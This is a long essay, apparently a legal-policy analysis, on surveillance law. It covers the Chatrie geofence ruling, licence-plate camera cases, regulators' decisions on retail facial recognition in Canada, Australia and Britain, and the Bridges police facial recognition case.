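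Six justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, found that everything that had mattered in *Carpenter* applied more strongly here. Location History recorded about 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and far more precisely. Police could also search it by place as easily as by person, to find out who had been at a crime scene, a protest march or a private home. Kagan added that users consult Location History as a kind of journal, to recall a restaurant or a walk, and so regard it as their own, unlike a phone company's tower logs.

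The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. It wanted a grace period of some hours in which officers would need no warrant, and cited *Knotts*, where the police had followed the car for hours. Kagan rejected the idea because two hours of data can show who visited a particular clinic or attended a political rally. Earlier cases had also set no minimum amount. Under *Kyllo*, an officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* totaled 18 minutes. A grace period would also be easy to abuse. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

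Her most important point about stored data is that a time limit hardly restricts officers who can choose any two hours from a record of everything, because with hindsight they know which two hours they want. This changes which body of data raises the concern behind the mosaic theory. In *Jones* it was the 28 days of data that the police had gathered, while in *Chatrie* it was the whole database, most of which the police never saw.

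Kagan distinguished *Knotts* in two ways. The beeper was rudimentary, and police had used it to follow a car on public roads, while people also carry phones indoors. The circle around the credit union included a church, and the second batch of data showed people travelling to homes, a school and a hospital. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers cannot know beforehand what they will find, so the results of a search cannot make it lawful.

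The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, because users had to switch on Location History and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan noted that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but did not tell them in those prompts how often it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or storing a photo, requires similar consent, so a rule that removed protection whenever someone accepted a service would leave very little protected.

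The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, to consider whether each step had been specific enough and supported by probable cause. Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed, because the officers chose whom to examine more closely without going back to the magistrate. They had at first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google, not a magistrate, insisted.

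### Gorsuch and the dissents

Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have discarded *Katz*. He asked whether the Location History was Chatrie's property, one of the "papers" and "effects" that the Fourth Amendment names, and concluded that it was. Google's terms had called the data the user's information, and Google had promised to guard it against unauthorised access. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. In his view, Chatrie did not give up the data by leaving it on Google's servers, just as a driver does not give up a car by handing the keys to a valet.

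This approach avoids all argument about duration, because police who read one page of a diary have searched the diary. It would give the woman in the green coat much less protection, because she has no account with the station and cannot edit or delete its recordings, which would ordinarily be considered the station's property. A theory based on ownership therefore gives people little protection from searches of records that others keep about them.

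Gorsuch also asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. The majority gave no short reply, but its opinion suggests one. An officer has to pick a person to tail and can follow him only from then on. Google had in effect already tailed everyone in the circle, and the police chose among them almost four weeks later.

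Justice Alito dissented, and Justices Thomas and Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. He called the decision advisory because Chatrie's conviction would almost certainly stand. The officers had relied on a warrant, and courts generally admit evidence obtained in good faith under a warrant that later proves defective. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) makes the same prediction. Alito also thought two hours of location data around a public place was far too little to reveal all of anyone's movements, and he stressed that Chatrie had chosen to use the service. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that it did not extend to this case.

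Alito's best point is that police still need no warrant for bank records under the new rule, although card payments show which doctors people see and which causes they support. If location data deserves protection because it is revealing and hard to avoid, much the same is true of purchases and web searches. The majority limited its holding to phone location without explaining the difference in any detail, so lower courts have to guess how it applies to other kinds of record.

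### Does the public count the days?

Gorsuch complained that nobody knows whether *Katz* asks what privacy people actually expect or what they ought to expect, and that the justices are not equipped to measure actual expectations. Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tried to measure them in *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory* (2016), by surveying a representative sample of American adults about police tracking over different lengths of time. Duration made little difference to most respondents, who generally judged a day of tracking the same way as a month, whether or not they thought it violated their expectations of privacy.

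The finding fits poorly with Alito's version of the mosaic theory, which assumes that people tolerate brief tracking but object when it goes on. It fits better with Kagan's refusal to exempt two hours of tracking. It is also consistent with Martin and Nissenbaum's later finding that people respond more to the place revealed than to the coordinates, because a visit to a pharmacy reveals the same thing on the first day of tracking as on the thirtieth.

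The survey does not show that longer tracking is harmless. Respondents may not have worked out what a month of someone's movements can reveal. Few people would predict, for example, that Tuesday visits to a pharmacy disclose a course of treatment. Surveys measure what people expect and resent, whereas the mosaic theory is partly a claim about what investigators can learn. A court or a developer can accept that claim even if the public has not noticed it.

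### Cameras that read number plates

*Knotts* was about cars on public roads, whereas phones also go indoors. A number-plate camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. Police can compare each plate as it passes with a watchlist, for example of stolen cars, and receive an alert. They can also search for a plate to see where the cameras have recorded it in the past. In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, Wheeler recalls working as a crime analyst in Troy, New York, where the first readers were mounted in patrol cars. The selling point was the live alert, but police used the records to look up past locations from the beginning.

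The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that Flock Safety, the leading US supplier, now operates about 120,000 cameras. Its examples of misuse include a Kansas police chief who used the system to stalk his former girlfriend. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that in May 2025 authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and wanted to get her to a hospital. The search would return the same list of places whether it was used to rescue her or to prosecute her.

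In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, challenged the city's whole number-plate camera programme rather than a single search in a criminal trial. Norfolk had 176 cameras in 75 clusters, which recorded one plaintiff 475 times and the other 325 times in about four months. The Institute for Justice (2025), which represented them, argued that surveillance can be a search despite gaps between cameras if the police can still infer people's habits from the sightings.

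The judge ruled for the city in January because the cameras stood at fixed points on public roads and did not follow anyone continuously. They therefore did not record the whole of a person's movements, which was the standard he took from *Carpenter*. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* also stresses that the system deleted records after 21 days and did not show where people parked, lingered or slept. But camera records can sometimes suggest where someone sleeps. A car that passes the same camera at the edge of a housing estate at seven every evening and eight every morning probably spends the night there.

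Norfolk won before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, and the first major ruling the other way came after it. In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with California plates, driven by Melisa Kyle. He searched Flock's national database and found more than fifty sightings of the car over a month, in several states. He then stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Accounts differ on whether he saw a traffic violation before he searched the database. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, writes that he had seen the car change lanes without signalling. According to Reason's *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma* (2026), he had seen no violation when he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for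 the search.

On 1 October, in *United States v. Kyle*, Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. She accepted that plate cameras reveal less than phones. But phone owners also move about in public, where anyone can see them, and the Supreme Court had still found a search. She was troubled that the system recorded every vehicle without suspicion and let officers consult the records later for any purpose. She also looked ahead to a network so dense that it would resemble a fleet of drones over a city.

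Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama disagreed in November. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had relied on Hill's decision. Lewis applied the rule in *Knotts* about travel on public roads and described each record as a snapshot of a car at one moment. He judged Flock's system as it stood and refused to guess how it might grow. He had some support from the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, which had earlier approved plate readers in a short unpublished opinion.

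*Chatrie* does not settle the disagreement, because plate cameras record cars only on roads, as the beeper did, but like Location History they record everybody and let police look back at past movements. Lewis gave more weight to the cameras being limited to roads, and Hill gave more weight to the record they create.

The numbers do not explain the results either.

| Case | Device | Locations recorded | Period | Search? |
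|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Beeper | Live signal, no record | One journey | No |
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS tracker | Near-continuous | 28 days | Yes |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell towers | About 101 a day | 7 days | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | Plate cameras | About 4 a day for one plaintiff | About four months | No |
| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Location History | About 720 a day | 2 hours | Yes |
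| *Kyle* (October 2026) | Plate cameras | Fewer than 2 a day | One month | Yes |

Norfolk's cameras recorded one plaintiff more than twice as often as Flock's network recorded Kyle, yet the plaintiff lost and Kyle won. Other differences between the cases may matter more. Kyle's sightings came from several states, while Norfolk's cameras covered one city. Hill was also ruling on a search that a deputy had made on little more than curiosity, while the Norfolk judge was ruling on the camera system itself.

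Most courts still side with Norfolk and Alabama. The day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's cameras, and Reason describes such challenges as almost always unsuccessful. Hill's ruling binds no other court, and Flock has said that it expects a higher court to overturn it. The Norfolk plaintiffs have appealed to the Fourth Circuit. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk Brief* (Cavedon, 2026) sets out the libertarian Cato Institute's case in support of them. The Fourth Circuit's judges split seven to seven in *Chatrie* on whether there had been a search, and they must now apply the Supreme Court's answer to number-plate cameras, which the Supreme Court did not mention.

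### Always, never or sometimes

Kerr argues that a coherent rule for plate cameras must treat looking up a car's past locations as either always a search or never one. This follows from his objections to the mosaic theory. Under that theory a court adds up observations, so it has to decide how long the watching must last, how much it must capture, and whether sightings from different devices or agencies count towards the same total. With plate cameras, the result would also depend on how many cameras a city has, where they are and how often the suspect drives. An officer typing in a plate knows little of this before the results appear. The lookup might be lawful if the car had passed three cameras and unlawful if it had passed three hundred. Kagan rejected making legality depend on results in this way.

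The case for never requiring a warrant is that the law makes drivers display plates so that other people can read them. In *State v. Simonson*, which Flock Safety cites, a Washington State appeals court called a camera's capture a momentary observation and considered the number of photographs irrelevant. The case for always requiring one starts from *Chatrie* and holds that a lookup draws on a record of everybody, so the number of entries it returns should not matter. This rule would sometimes hinder investigations. Police would need a warrant to learn whether a car involved in a hit-and-run had passed a camera an hour earlier, unless the emergency exception, which Kagan left intact, applied.

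Several judges have looked for a middle position. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts considered four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod. It found that their use was not a search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would be. In *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Kerr wrote that he believed this was the first appellate ruling on the question. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the judge called the issue "close and difficult".

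One defence of a threshold is that the law accepts arbitrary numbers elsewhere. American police must generally bring a person arrested without a warrant before a magistrate within 48 hours, although the 49th hour is not different in kind. A limit on how many days of records an officer may view would be just as arbitrary and usable, and the officer would know the number of days in advance, unlike the number of cameras. But Kagan's example of the officer who asks for six hours and then for six more applies to this limit too, and *Chatrie* gives lower courts little encouragement to set one.

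Wheeler's distinction between live alerts and searches of stored history makes a better middle rule. It depends on the kind of act the officer performs, which the officer always knows, rather than on how much the act reveals. Checking a passing plate against a list of stolen cars and then discarding the record is close to what patrol officers have always done. Searching last month's records gives police information they could otherwise have gotten only by assigning someone to follow the car. Kerr's objection has little force against this rule, because the rule applies "never" to one act and "always" to the other.

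The distinction between live alerts and stored history weakens when alerts accumulate. If an officer puts a former girlfriend's plate on a watchlist, the system will report her each time she passes a camera, and a month of alerts will reveal as much as a month of stored history. The rule would need to treat accumulated alerts about one person as stored history and require a good reason for putting anyone on the list.

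### What the system keeps

Few lawsuits have yet dealt with AI added to plate readers, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Eyes on the Road*. But the disagreement over ordinary plate cameras is already relevant to AI systems, which can record people on foot as the cameras record cars. If software at the railway station describes the woman in the green coat to a guard and keeps nothing, even a judge who agreed with Hill would find little to object to. But if the software stores the description with a time and a faceprint, and does the same for everyone else, it has built the kind of database that worried Kagan, whether or not anyone has yet asked about the woman.

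A developer who checks only individual answers would miss tracking spread across several questions. "Was a woman in a green coat here at nine?" and "Did the same woman go into the pharmacy?" are each modest questions, but together the answers reveal her route. A cap on sightings per request would fail in the same way as Kagan's six-hour limit, because the person asking could start a new conversation. The limit has to apply when the system links a new observation of someone to an older one, because that is when observation becomes tracking.

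An AI system that keeps no memory between conversations can still track a person if a user uploads forty photographs of the same street and asks which ones show that person. The user has supplied the record of sightings, so a rule that covered only the developer's own storage would not apply.

Developers that hold location data can protect people most reliably by no longer holding it. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The change took effect almost a year before the Supreme Court ruled, and it protects people from every request, including those a court would have approved. Other companies' apps still collect location data, and the UNC School of Government gives Starbucks as an example. A station that deleted its sightings within minutes would give passengers similar protection,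 but it would have nothing to search when the woman goes missing and her family asks for help.

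## Face recognition in shops and shopping malls

The constitutional rules on phones and number plates apply only to the police, so the limits on a shop that installs its own cameras come mostly from privacy statutes. Regulators in Canada and Australia have applied those statutes to face recognition in detail. In both leading cases, the company's software deleted pictures of most faces within milliseconds, and the company argued that it had therefore collected nothing the law protected.

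### Cameras in the mall directories

In the summer of 2018, a Reddit user posted a photograph of a digital directory at the Chinook Centre, a mall in Calgary. Its screen showed code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, had put cameras behind the glass of its touch-screen maps and ran them in 12 Canadian malls for about two months to count visitors and estimate their ages and sexes. After press reports, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated together. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) sets out their findings.

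When somebody stood at a map, the software detected their face and held a cropped picture of it in memory for a few milliseconds. A program called FaceNet converted the picture into a faceprint, which helped the software tell apart several people at the same screen. The software also estimated how likely the person was to be male or female, and to be in each of eight age groups. In one example, it estimated a 54 percent chance that the person was aged 38 to 43 and a 33 percent chance that they were 48 to 53. The system then overwrote the picture.

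Cadillac Fairview told the investigators that it kept only the anonymous estimates. But when the investigators obtained the database from its supplier, Mappedin, they found 5,061,324 faceprints, each stored with the time, the mall and the camera. Mappedin could not explain why it had kept them, because the programmer responsible had left the company. The server was out of use but easy to reactivate. The system's reports on ages and traffic did not show that the faceprints existed.

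Canadian privacy law protects information about an identifiable individual. The company argued that its data were anonymous because it had no names and no watchlist to compare the faces with. The commissioners accepted that nobody had tried to identify a visitor, and that an estimate of age and sex would not be personal information by itself. But each faceprint came from a particular face and could help to distinguish it from others. They thought that a faceprint combined with a time and place created more than a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the visitor.

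The same investigation also examined how Cadillac Fairview used its Wi-Fi network to estimate which zone of a mall each phone was in. The Toronto Eaton Centre had 29 zones. The company compared a phone's hardware address to a number plate, which is visible to everyone on the road and attached to a device rather than a person. The commissioners found no breach, because the supplier had scrambled the addresses and the zones were too broad to link a phone to its holder. The company could therefore follow an unnamed phone around a mall without consent, but it needed consent to make a faceprint of someone reading a mall map, even if only to estimate their age.

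### Notice at the mall entrance

Cadillac Fairview argued that its privacy policy had provided any consent it needed. Stickers on the entrance doors read "For your safety and security these premises are video recorded" and gave the address of the company's home page. The policy was 5,000 words long, and a passage about cameras and "demographic information" appeared about 2,300 words in. When an investigator asked for a copy at the Eaton Centre's guest services desk, the employee seemed confused and said there wasn't one. On a second visit, the employee printed a shorter statement.

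The commissioners rejected this argument for two reasons. First, a company must normally get express consent if the information is sensitive or if people would not reasonably expect it to be collected, and here both were true. A visitor looking for a shoe shop would not expect the map to measure her face. Second, the stickers gave safety as the only purpose, so even a visitor who read one had no reason to look further.

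Under Canadian privacy law, people's reasonable expectations help determine what consent a company needs, and the less they expect a practice, the more explicit the consent must be. Under *Katz*, by contrast, a person who should expect to be watched may lose protection altogether.

The commissioners recommended that the screen show a message as soon as the software detected a face, explain what would happen next and let visitors refuse and still use the map. The message would depend on face detection, which suggests that the commissioners objected less to detecting a face than to what the system did afterwards. Cadillac Fairview had already switched the software off, and it deleted the data it did not need for legal purposes. It disputed the findings and refused to promise that it would seek express consent if it used the technology again.

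### The class action

Shoppers then sued on behalf of everyone who had used the maps. In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Forth, 2025), a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to let the case proceed as a class action. She thought it "at least arguable" that people in a mall can reasonably expect nobody to take biometric information from them without their knowledge, but the claim failed for lack of evidence. She admitted the commissioners' report as background but not as proof of its findings, so the plaintiffs had to show by other means that the software had recorded faces or biometric data.

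The plaintiffs' technical expert wrote his first report without examining any of the software. Cadillac Fairview's expert, Richard Zhang, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, ran 35 photographs of two plaintiffs through the software and searched the database for the faceprint closest to each. Joshua Cleaver had used maps in Vancouver, but none of his closest matches came from British Columbia. Curtis Kieres had visited Calgary from 9 to 12 July 2018, but his closest matches dated from 13 and 21 July. Zhang concluded that every match was wrong, that the faceprints were not unique to anyone and that nobody could turn them back into faces.

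The experiment is good evidence that the database was a poor tool for picking one shopper out of five million records, but weaker evidence that the faceprints were harmless. The plaintiffs' expert later narrowed the search to men of about Kieres's age at the Chinook Centre during his trip, which left 1,503 records. Zhang replied, correctly, that a short list does not confirm anyone's identity. But if Kieres is on the list, his closest match among 1,503 faces is far more likely to be correct than his closest match among five million. Zhang also claimed that faceprints are irreversible, but the National Academies found that software can, with some difficulty, rebuild a similar face from one.

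On 21 August 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. Booth (2026), in *BC Court Of Appeal*, quotes its conclusion that there was "no basis in fact" for the allegation that the company had recorded facial images or biometric information. Mach (2026) reports in *BCCA* that Justice Mayer also found no sign that the company's conduct had caused damage. The commissioners had counted five million pieces of sensitive information in a database, but the courts did not treat it as proof of the allegation. Neither court ruled that a mall may compute visitors' faceprints without asking. The result leaves shoppers heavily dependent on a regulator willing to inspect the database, and in this case the regulators imposed no penalty.

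### Matching every customer at Bunnings

Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware warehouses, used face recognition to look for a few hundred people it considered violent or criminal, whereas Cadillac Fairview was not looking for anyone in particular. According to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*, Bunnings built a watchlist using pictures from its own cameras and from state police. Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and software converted each face into a faceprint and compared it with the list. A match alerted an employee, who could call the police or have the person removed. The system deleted everyone else's data in about four milliseconds. Bunnings used the system in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021.

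Australian law generally requires consent before an organisation collects biometric information. One exception applies if the organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct and reasonably believes that collecting the information is necessary to take appropriate action. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that Bunnings' use of facial recognition in its stores did not qualify for this exception. Kind explains in *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision* that the system could make false matches, that a mask or balaclava could defeat it, and that repeat offenders were only a small part of the stores' security problem. To find those offenders, Bunnings had probably scanned hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge.

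Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision, and on 4 February 2026 the tribunal partly overturned it. It agreed with Kind that a few milliseconds were long enough to count as collection. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, it also rejected the argument that a string of numbers was not biometric information. But the tribunal held that Bunnings did not need consent.

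The main legal dispute was about the word "necessary". Kind argued that it meant essential. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' reading, taken from the regulator's own guidelines, that the collection must be more than helpful or convenient but need not be indispensable. The tribunal also judged the system against a narrower problem, repeat offending, which Bunnings said it had bought the system to solve. Kind had judged it against all crime in the stores and found that it dealt with little of it. A company that defines its purpose narrowly enough can nearly always show that its technology suits that purpose, so the stated purpose deserves as much scrutiny as the technology.

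Rapid deletion helped Bunnings show that its collection was proportionate, but not that it had collected nothing. Human checks on matches also helped show proportionality, as did the particular dangers of the stores, which are large, have several entrances, sell axes and drills, and let customers drive vehicles inside.

Although Bunnings had a legal excuse for not obtaining customers' consent, the tribunal upheld the findings that it had failed to tell them about the face recognition and had carried out no proper risk assessment. Early signs mentioned only video surveillance, and later ones stated that it "may include facial recognition". Neither version explained what the system did or what would happen after a match.

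Privacy Commissioner Kind did not appeal the ruling. In the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat it as a case study rather than "a green light". Margarita Vladimirova, an academic at Monash University, warns in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that facial recognition could spread through shops and other privately owned spaces. Squire Patton Boggs has suggested to clients that open-air markets, where vehicles drive in and stallholders handle potential weapons, may face similar conditions.

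### The returns counter at Kmart

Kmart Australia, which has the same parent company as Bunnings, used face recognition in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to detect refund fraud. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, describes two databases. The first was a watchlist of people whom staff suspected of refund fraud, shared by all 28 stores. The second was specific to each store and held the faces of everyone who had entered that store.

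When a customer came to the returns counter, Kmart's software compared her face with both. If she asked for a refund without a receipt, for example, staff could replay the footage of her arrival, presumably to see whether she had brought the item in. Kmart could therefore link a customer's arrival to her visit to the counter without needing her name.

Kind found in August 2025 that Kmart had broken the law by collecting face data without consent or proper notice. She ordered it to publish an apology and eventually destroy the data. Kmart applied for a review, and the tribunal has scheduled hearings for early 2027.

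The Bunnings ruling should help Kmart, because Kind decided the Kmart case before the tribunal had settled on the looser meaning of "necessary". Kmart has a weaker case on the facts, though. It kept innocent customers' facial data for a period, while Bunnings deleted it almost at once. Kmart's stated purpose was to stop fraudulent refunds, and violence was a secondary concern. A store can also check refunds by asking for receipts, but receipts don't help it recognise violent people as they enter.

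### Why the regulators did not ask whether a shop is public

In these decisions, the regulators asked whether the company needed the information badly enough to justify the intrusion, and whether it had told people. None of the decisions depended on whether the shop was a public place. In the aerial cases, the police were usually allowed to observe what any passer-by could see. The Canadian commissioners answered that reasoning by quoting an English court, which had pointed out that fingertip ridges are also visible to anyone, yet a fingerprint still identifies its owner precisely.

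The place still matters as evidence of whether facial recognition is needed. In its guide to facial recognition, updated in July 2026, the OAIC tells companies with several premises to consider differences in size, number of entrances, goods on sale and whether a store stands alone or inside a mall. A hardware warehouse and the pharmacy that the woman in the green coat visits are equally open to the public. The pharmacy may have a history of threats against staff, but it would need a stronger reason than the warehouse because a faceprint taken at its door also records that someone sought medicine.

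*From cameras to compliance*, a commentary on the Kmart case by the law firm Clayton Utz, suggests that regulators may treat face recognition in a transport hub differently from face recognition in a shop, because people's expectations differ between the two.

This approach holds up better as new devices become common than *Kyllo*'s condition about general public use, because a system does not become necessary just because everyone can buy one. A shop also cannot justify a system just by putting up a sign, because Australian law requires a lawful reason for scanning the shopper as well as the sign.

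A notice gives shoppers a real choice only if they see it before a camera captures their faces and they can shop elsewhere. Someone collecting a prescription from the only pharmacy nearby would have little choice, however good the sign. The Lawyer Mag's *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* reports that the July guide expects shops to tell customers beforehand wherever practicable, and that general references to CCTV are not enough.

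The approach is weak because much of the evidence comes from the company, which defines the problem, tests the technology and knows how many matches were wrong. Decisions also come late. Bunnings' stores had stopped using the system more than four years before the tribunal ruled, and if the Kmart hearings go ahead in 2027, they will concern cameras that have been off since 2022.

### Violence, theft and wrong accusations

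Retailers have a serious case for using face recognition. Bunnings released footage of customers attacking staff, and the tribunal accepted employees' evidence about threats, theft and the effect of abuse on them. It also heard that the system had identified known offenders and reduced theft. An employee who has been punched has good reason to want a warning if the attacker returns, and a guard with a few photographs on a noticeboard may not recognise him.

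Some of the figures show less than retailers suggest. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that Kmart's parent company, Wesfarmers, said threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85 percent between August 2024 and March 2025, while other threatening incidents rose by 28 percent. Wesfarmers linked the rise to the loss of face recognition, but Kmart had switched the system off in July 2022, two years before the period began, so the loss cannot easily explain a sudden rise in 2024. The figures do support the company's narrower point that refund counters are dangerous places to work.

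The case against face recognition in shops rests partly on wrongful accusations. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, published in October 2026, describes how the discount chain Home Bargains accused a man of shoplifting and ordered him to leave when he and his wife had come in for vitamins. In another case, the grocer Budgens told a woman to leave and accused her of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months.

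Errors of this kind have two sources. The software may match an innocent person's face to somebody else's entry, or it may correctly match a person whom staff should never have put on the list. Facewatch, a British company, supplies face recognition to Home Bargains and other retailers. In a well-known case of the second kind, two Home Bargains shops near Manchester turned away a woman in 2025 because staff had listed her for stealing toilet roll that she had paid for. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented this, because the software had identified her correctly.

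Facewatch's system also lets shops use each other's reports, so a mistake in one shop can affect how a person is treated in another. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, accepted that the company had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime, after Facewatch agreed to changes such as focusing on repeat and serious offenders.

Longer lists also produce more false matches. Suppose again that a system wrongly matches one in every million pairs of strangers. With 300 people on a watchlist, about one innocent customer in 3,300 will set off an alert, which might be one a day in a busy store. With 30,000 people on a shared list, about one in 33 will. Staff can compare the two pictures before approaching anyone, as Bunnings' employees did, and this is probably the most useful safeguard against a false match. It doesn't help people whom staff listed by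 mistake. They need a quick way to find out who made the entry and have it removed.

### Searching the footage afterwards at Tesco

*Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), a summary of press coverage from the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the supermarket chain will run face recognition on stored footage instead of comparing faces as people walk in. Tesco will also adopt Auror, a platform on which retailers record incidents and can share them with the police. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, argued that such systems have led shops to wrongly blacklist hundreds of people, and that only the police and intelligence agencies should use face recognition, and only for the most serious crimes.

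Searching images later, instead of sounding an alarm when a customer walks in, avoids some of the harm because an employee has time to check the images before anyone accuses the customer. The search can also start from a theft, which gives the shop a reason to look for a particular face. Bunnings' system, by contrast, compared every customer with the list because any of them might have been on it.

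But the search still has to compute faceprints for other people in the footage to tell which of them is the thief. Under the reasoning of the Canadian commissioners and the Australian tribunal, that would count as collecting biometric information about each person, whether it happens at the door or a week later. British regulators would apply their own law to much the same facts.

Searching recorded footage may create a worse storage problem than live recognition, because the shop has to keep video of all its customers, whereas a live system can discard a stranger's face in four milliseconds. Stored video also becomes more revealing with age, because new software can analyse old images. Better software could not have extracted more from Cadillac Fairview's faceprints, which were kept without the original images. The concern is the one Justice Kagan raised in *Chatrie*, that whoever holds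 a record of everybody can decide afterwards whom to look for.

Whether Tesco's plan is more or less intrusive than live matching depends on how long it keeps the footage and what may trigger a search. A rule that staff may search only for the suspect in a recorded incident, and must delete everyone else's faceprints immediately, would keep most of the benefit. A similar rule would suit an AI assistant that a shopkeeper asks to search uploaded recordings.

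### When the mall's cameras feed the police

Hong Kong's police run a network of surveillance cameras called SmartView, and there is a plan to connect shopping mall cameras to it. Shoppers would see no difference, but in the terms of contextual integrity, the recipient of the pictures would change from the mall's guards to the police, and the purpose would change from protecting the mall to whatever the police may lawfully do.

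Malls already hand recordings to the police after a crime, but an officer has to ask about a particular incident, and the mall can refuse or insist on a court order. A permanent police connection to the mall's cameras removes that step for every visitor, including those who are never near a crime. A sign like Cadillac Fairview's, which mentioned only safety and security, would not tell visitors about the connection. If the police also ran face recognition on the feed, they would be checking visitors against police records, and the mall's owner might not know whom they were looking for.

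Police images can also reach shops. Bunnings' watchlist included pictures from state police, which made police suspicion a reason for a private company to remove someone from its shop. A context boundary drawn around the mall would not cover transfers in either direction, so it has to apply to the transfers themselves, with a new justification each time images pass between the owner and the police.

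### Banning it in shops

Some cities have considered the simpler rule of banning face recognition in businesses open to the public, known in American law as public accommodations. Portland, Oregon, has banned its private use in such places since 2021. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, reports that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, endorsed a similar bill in November 2026. The bill, Intro 0213, would ban face recognition and other biometric surveillance in public accommodations, including grocery stores and sports arenas, but the council has not passed it. New York already requires businesses that collect biometric identifiers from customers to post a sign.

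Mamdani was responding to Madison Square Garden, whose owner had used face recognition to turn away lawyers from firms that were suing the company. This was clearly wrong even without a proportionality test, but the city requires only a sign, so the owner could do it as long as it put one up. A ban would protect the lawyers without making them wait years for a tribunal.

A ban would also take face recognition away from shops with Bunnings' problems, where employees deal with people who have already attacked them. Its effect would depend largely on how legislators defined the banned technology. Cadillac Fairview always maintained that it used face detection, not face recognition, and a ban limited to systems that look people up on a watchlist would not have covered its cameras.

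## Live facial recognition in stations and streets

Shops use face recognition on their own premises, and a customer who objects can usually shop elsewhere, but the police can use it almost anywhere the public goes. London's Metropolitan Police has used it since 2016 under general policing powers that are much older than the technology. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought what Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, calls the first successful legal challenge to police use of the technology.

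### Half a million faces in South Wales

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mainly at large public events, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Officers fixed cameras to vans or poles. The software could scan 50 faces a second and compared each with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. When it found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The system immediately deleted the face images and faceprints of people it did not match, but the force kept the video for 31 days. The force aimed to scan as many people as it could and may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of them belonging to people of no interest to the police.

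Bridges believed that the cameras had filmed him twice. On 21 December 2017 the force parked a camera van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, from 8 am to 4 pm. The three watchlists covered one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software flagged ten people, two of them wrongly, and the police made two arrests.

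The following March, a van stood outside an arena hosting a defence exhibition, where Bridges was protesting. The software recognised a woman who had made a false bomb report about the same event a year earlier. Officers told the event's commander, who took no further action. Bridges said that on both days he was close to the van before he knew the police were using face recognition.

### Why the choice of street mattered

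Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". Judges take this to require published rules that are clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use a power, and that do not leave its scope to the officials using it. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had no such rules on who could be put on a facial recognition watchlist (the "who question") or where the cameras could be used (the "where question").

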